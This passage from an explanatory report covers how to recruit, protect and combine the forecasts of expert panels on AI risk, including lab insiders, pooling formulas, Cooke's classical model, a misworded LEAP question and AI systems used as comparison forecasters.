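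The organiser can publish a register of members' names and interests and still keep their forecasts anonymous if she publishes the forecasts separately, without names. She should also avoid reporting averages for very small groups. If the register lists two people from one lab and the report gives that lab's average, each of them can work out the other's forecast exactly.

### Filling the seats

Lab staff are hard to recruit. When Murphy and colleagues set up LEAP, they drew up a list for each kind of expert, and the industry list produced by far the smallest share of participants.

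| Source list | People on the list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |

These counts group people by the list where the organisers found them. Some turned out to work in a different sector than their list suggested, so LEAP ended up with 76 members in industry. The organisers started with 561 industry names and had to nearly triple the list. At the same rate, an organiser who wants six people from industry needs about 170 names, and would need more to get six from frontier labs, whose staff were underrepresented among those who replied.

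Industry members are harder to recruit than to keep. Between the second and third surveys, the number of completed responses fell by 5.3% in industry, more than in computer science (4.7%) or economics (1.7%) but less than in policy (7.2%). So the organiser should put most of her effort into the invitation. LEAP's fee of $2,000 for a full year is probably not much to a lab engineer. A short commitment, a personal approach from someone the engineer respects and a written promise of anonymity may be more persuasive.

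The people who accept may also share an outlook. About 28% of those who answered LEAP's first survey had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave those members' answers less weight, to match their share of the invitation list, the overall results hardly changed. A panel of 20 would be too small for such a correction to work well, so the organiser should check the balance of views before filling the last seats.

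The panel's organizer should spread the insiders across several labs. If six people come from one lab and their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of their average is 58% of one person's variance. If two people come from each of three labs, and their errors correlate at 0.5 within a lab and 0.3 between labs, the variance falls to 45%. The organizer also gets private information from three labs, and a detailed comment is harder to trace to one person. Staff from different labs shouldn't hear one another's confidential evidence, though, so she should take any such evidence in separate sessions.

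A cap on seats per company spreads them among companies but doesn't limit the industry's total share. Under the UN's limit of two members per organisation, 20 companies could in principle fill all 40 seats. A panel therefore also needs a limit on the total number of lab staff, and companies with the same owner should count as one.

The UN applies the same limit of two to nationality, which probably restricts lab staff more because so many frontier labs are American. The panel's two American members are both university professors, and its five company employees hold seats for Ethiopia, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. The nationality limit may also keep out some of the world's best experts, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. A forecasting panel that doesn't have to represent countries doesn't need this limit.

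Former employees can substitute for current ones on some questions. Their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months, so a one-year cooling-off period would remove most of their advantage in forecasting the next benchmark score. What they know about how managers respond to bad news, or how carefully a company tests its safeguards, should last longer, so they are more useful on panels about catastrophe or safety thresholds. Some will have left because they disagreed with the company, and others may hope to go back, so the organiser should ask why they left as well as what financial interests they hold.

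Confidentiality agreements can bind both insiders and outsiders. Before appointing a current lab employee, the organiser should ask the company to agree in writing that the employee may take part in a personal capacity and give probabilities, and that managers won't ask to see those forecasts. Most lab employees won't have the authority to settle this themselves. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, unpublished results may move the share price, so panel members who hear them should agree not to trade.

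If the panel needs confidential information, it can use a "clean team", as companies do when they negotiate a merger. A few people with no vote or stake read the documents under a confidentiality agreement, on the lab's premises if necessary, and tell the panel only what is relevant to its question. The panel can then publish a summary of its report and give the full version to a regulator.

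## Combining the forecasts and testing the result

The organiser has to combine the final estimates into something a minister or company board can use. Her choice of formula can change the result as much as her choice of members, so she should settle on a formula and write it down before she sees any forecasts.

### Ways to get one number

The median is the middle forecast, so one member with an extreme view can't move it far, whether that view comes from alarm or from owning shares. But when forecasts fall into clusters, a few extra people on one side can move the median from one cluster to another.

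The plain average of probabilities uses everyone's answer, but high answers dominate it. If four people say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the average is 10.8%. Averaging is the right method if the organiser believes that one of the forecasters is correct and has no idea which.

Averaging log-odds gives a lower figure for the same five answers, 2.5%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.25. The organiser takes the logarithm of each person's odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. This scale suits rare events because doubling the odds is the same size of step at any level, so going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. However, answers near zero can outweigh the rest, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero. The organiser can prevent that by setting a lowest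 permitted answer in advance.

Theorists have argued about which average is more rational. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) defends the family of methods that includes log-odds averaging. It cites a proof about people who start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Someone who learned all their forecasts and updated correctly would not arrive at a weighted plain average, except in trivial cases. The proof matters less for a panel on AI risk, because sceptics and worried forecasters seem to start from quite different beliefs.

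For quantities, such as next year's revenue, organisers often average everyone's best guess. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) advise against this in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of their medians was 533. Merging the experts' full probability distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from merging distributions with equal weights.

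Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also produce false confidence. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps with neither.

### One panel, six answers

Suppose a panel of six insiders, ten independent researchers and 14 superforecasters estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe. For simplicity, every insider says 30%, every researcher says 15% and every superforecaster says 6%. A government has said a new rule will take effect if the panel's combined estimate is 15% or more.

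| Method | Result | Does the rule take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the insiders, average the other groups' log-odds | 10% | No |
| Equal weight per person, average log-odds | 12% | No |
| Equal weight per group, average log-odds | 14% | No |
| Median of the three groups | 15% | Yes |
| Equal weight per group, plain average | 17% | Yes |
| Group weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, average log-odds | 18% | Yes |

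For the third row, the log-odds of the three medians are −0.85, −1.73 and −2.75. Their average is −1.78, which converts back to a little over 14%. In the last row, insiders get the most weight because they were the most accurate on questions about AI capability.

Every row uses the same forecasts from the panel, yet the rule takes effect in half the rows. A pooled figure published alone would hide this, so the organiser should publish the three medians next to it. The government should write the pooling method into the rule before anyone forecasts, because otherwise each side will argue for whichever formula gives the answer it wants.

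Giving each person equal weight makes the result depend on recruitment. Superforecasters are easier to recruit than lab staff, so their view gets more than twice the insiders' weight here only because more of them accepted the invitation. The median forecast of all 30 people is 15%, but it would fall to 6% if three more superforecasters joined.

Giving each group equal weight is a reasonable default because it limits the error when nobody knows which group to trust, as the error formula for mixed panels showed. The organiser could do better with good evidence about the forecasters' accuracy.

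### Weights earned on seed questions

The best-developed way to get that evidence is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke devised in the late 1980s. Experts answer the questions that matter and also seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. For each seed question, an expert gives three values, which the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values mark off four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert is well calibrated.

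The model gives each expert two scores. The first measures calibration, or how well her stated probabilities match what happened. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formula. For each of the four bins, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in the bin and *p* is the share that should have. The organiser adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the bins and multiplies the sum by twice the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a total at least that large by chance.

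With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about two true answers outside her 90% ranges. An expert with two answers above her ranges and two below, and the rest split evenly around her medians, scores about 0.62. Doubling the misses to four above and four below cuts the score about a hundredfold, to 0.006.

The second score measures informativeness, or how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range. It stops people from earning a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they are sure to contain the true value. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

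Experts need this kind of checking. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015.

The weights perform very well on the questions used to set them, but this proves little. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted combination beat equal weights in 42.

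The weighted combinations beat the equal ones overall because they were more informative. On the held-out questions they were slightly less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they gave much narrower ranges. They did best when the panel contained one excellent expert and the model gave that person all the weight, which would be awkward for a panel meant to balance insiders against outsiders.

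Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers. Some earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. One found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke argues that this test was biased against his weights because it left out one question at a time.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a critique by Bolger and Rowe, who thought ten seed questions too few to show whether experts are calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best* describes the same problem in forecasting generally, where weights estimated from past scores are so noisy that a simple unweighted average often does better.

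Still, some experts are persistently more accurate than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled answers among the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ by chance alone. The differences between good and bad experts were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones. An organiser of a panel on AI risk has to ask whether those better experts would also be better at forecasting a catastrophe.

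### Why skill may not carry over to catastrophe

Colson and Cooke explain that they test weights on held-out seed questions because researchers can rarely observe the quantities they ask experts to estimate. The tests therefore show only that skill on some seed questions carries over to similar ones. An AI catastrophe is very different from a benchmark score, and in the 2022 persuasion tournament, members' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk.

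Lab staff may also get their weight from inside information. Someone who has seen her company's next model can answer a seed question about it almost perfectly, but her answer isn't evidence of how well she can judge whether a government could contain an engineered virus. The organiser can reduce this problem by choosing seed questions about several companies and about subjects such as past cyberattacks, and by leaving out any question whose answer a member might already have seen.

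Seed questions about AI also tend to share one cause, as the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament did, so one mistake can look like many. Calleo shows that the classical model penalizes experts too harshly when seed questions are related. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a residual correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent ones.

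It is better to apply earned weights only to the part of the forecast where members earned them. Suppose the insiders' 30% is a 60% chance of very powerful AI times a 50% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The researchers' 15% is 50% times 30%, and the superforecasters' 6% is 30% times 20%. The organiser can use the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first step and equal weights for the second. Averaging log-odds at each step gives 51% and 32%, so the total is about 16%, compared with 18% when the earned weights apply to the whole forecast. The earned weights would still affect the result, but the insiders' record on benchmarks would no longer give them extra influence over the estimate of how dangerous powerful AI would be.

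### Misread baselines and a misworded question

No formula for combining forecasts can correct answers to a question that people misread. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the risk of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

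The researchers split the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They gave the experts a baseline for each factor, which was its value when attackers get no real help from AI. The experts then estimated the value if attackers had an AI that could solve a given hacking task, and repeated this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. They gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts did all this twice, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.

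One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less effective. Murray and colleagues think the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, which implies that an AI that solves the hardest task is no more useful to a criminal than one that solves the easiest. Both may have been tired, since the study could require 50 sets of estimates per round.

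The four factors multiply, so an error in one carries through to that expert's total. If eight of nine experts agree and the ninth's total is mistakenly a third of theirs, the panel's plain average falls by 7%. If it is three times theirs, the average rises by 22%. An organiser can catch possible errors with a simple program that compares each answer with the baseline and with the same person's other answers. She should then ask the member whether he meant the answer, without suggesting a number, because he may have a good reason for it. For example, he may think that clumsy AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, an argument that appeared in the output of some of the AI systems that Murray and colleagues also used as simulated experts.

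Organisers sometimes misreport their own panel's forecasts. In its first survey, LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the organisers first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics objected, they changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

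An expert's forecast of how much of the panel will choose "rapid" can be far from the probability she gives to rapid progress. If she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress really is rapid, and 20% when it isn't, a forecast of 23% means she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If she expects 60% and 0%, the same forecast means about a 38% chance. Nobody knows how many members noticed the distinction, and at least one superforecaster later said he had answered the wrong question.

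Any calculation that treats the 23% as a probability has the same problem, including the one that combined it with LEAP's conditional risks of 5% and 1% to get a total risk of 1.9%. If the chance of rapid progress were 4% or 38% instead, the total would be 1.2% or 2.5%. The error hardly affects the overall risk in that calculation, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

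The odd wording lets the organisers score the forecasts by counting votes in 2030. A panel can keep that advantage by asking for each member's own probability and then the expected vote. Before sending out a question, the organiser should have a few people explain in their own words how they understand it.

### Four warning signs

Some problems show up only after the organiser has combined the answers.

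| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The result moves when the organiser leaves out one company's staff | Recalculate without each company in turn and publish the range |
| Insiders agree suspiciously closely | See whether they agree as closely on questions where they have no private information |
| Reasons cite facts nobody else can see | Have someone without a vote verify the fact, then recalculate without the forecasts that relied on it |
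| People change their answers towards the senior members | Compare their movement towards senior and junior members who started equally far away |

To illustrate the first check, suppose the six insiders in the earlier example come from three labs. Staff at lab A say 45% and 50%, at lab B 28% and 32%, and at lab C 10% and 12%. Their median is 30%, as before. Leaving out lab A lowers the median to 20% and the panel's figure, with equal weight per group, from 14% to 12%. Leaving out lab C raises the panel's figure to 16%, so two people from one company decide whether the rule takes effect. The organiser should keep both labs, but tell the government that the result depends on those two people.

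Insiders may agree closely because they have all seen the same test result for a model. If so, they should agree on that model's abilities and differ as much as usual about everything else. If they agree just as closely on how courts or hospitals will respond to AI, they probably share an outlook. The organiser can also check whether the insiders' answers to the seed questions mostly missed in the same direction.

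If the organiser ran the rounds in the order described earlier, she has each member's first estimate and their reason for changing it. When a secret fact has moved the panel, she can restore the first estimates of everyone who cited it and see how much the result changes. If a clean team can't confirm the fact, she should publish the figure without it and report the figure with it as depending on an unverified claim.

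When panelists move their forecasts towards a senior member's, it is hard to tell whether status or good arguments persuaded them. The test is to find cases where a senior and a junior member started equally far from a panelist's forecast, on opposite sides. If panelists mostly move towards the senior member and give no new fact or argument as the reason, status is probably influencing them, and the panel's anonymity has probably failed. Seniority is a poor reason to defer. Cooke writes in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

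A larger panel won't necessarily fix any of these problems. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make so many extreme errors that averages of their best guesses may never stabilise, however many people the organiser adds.

### AI systems as an extra comparison

The organiser can also compare the panel's forecasts with those of AI systems, the best of which now roughly match skilled human forecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. On questions drawn from databases, such as economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list.

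Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters behind the 2024 human score worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but others have confirmed its further point that ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price for some questions. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat the price.

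In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that the systems couldn't compete with the best people, but changed his mind within a year.

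Adding more AI systems doesn't always help. A team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's contest did 12 points worse than the professionals. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to groups of language models answering questions. The weights helped most when some models were unreliable, and equal averaging did about as well when all of them were strong. An organiser should therefore use a few systems with good public records, without elaborate weights.

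Nobody knows how well these systems forecast AI risk. Their track records come from questions that resolve within weeks or months, and many of those questions have a market price or a long data series to draw on, which a question about a catastrophe by 2050 does not. Their training data also includes the public debate about AI risk, so their forecasts may blend opinions the panel has already heard.

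The little evidence there is doesn't show whether AI models tend to give higher or lower forecasts than human experts. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower and varied less between the five simulated experts. Yet when the four leading models forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, their median was three times as high as that of LEAP's experts.

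It is also unclear whether a lab's own model counts as an outsider. The model usually has no unpublished information about the lab. But the lab decided how to train it, including how it discusses AI risk, and a version used inside the lab might have access to confidential documents. The model's forecasts could favor the lab without anyone intending it. Models from rival labs may not correct for this, because they were trained on much of the same text and may make the same errors.

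The safest course is to treat AI systems as a separate group and keep their forecasts out of the pooled figure. The organiser should give the same questions to models from several companies, including one with publicly downloadable weights, without showing them the panel's answers. She can then leave out each company's model in turn, as she does with its staff. If the models' forecasts differ widely from the panel's, she should look for a misread question or a missing fact before deciding which to believe.
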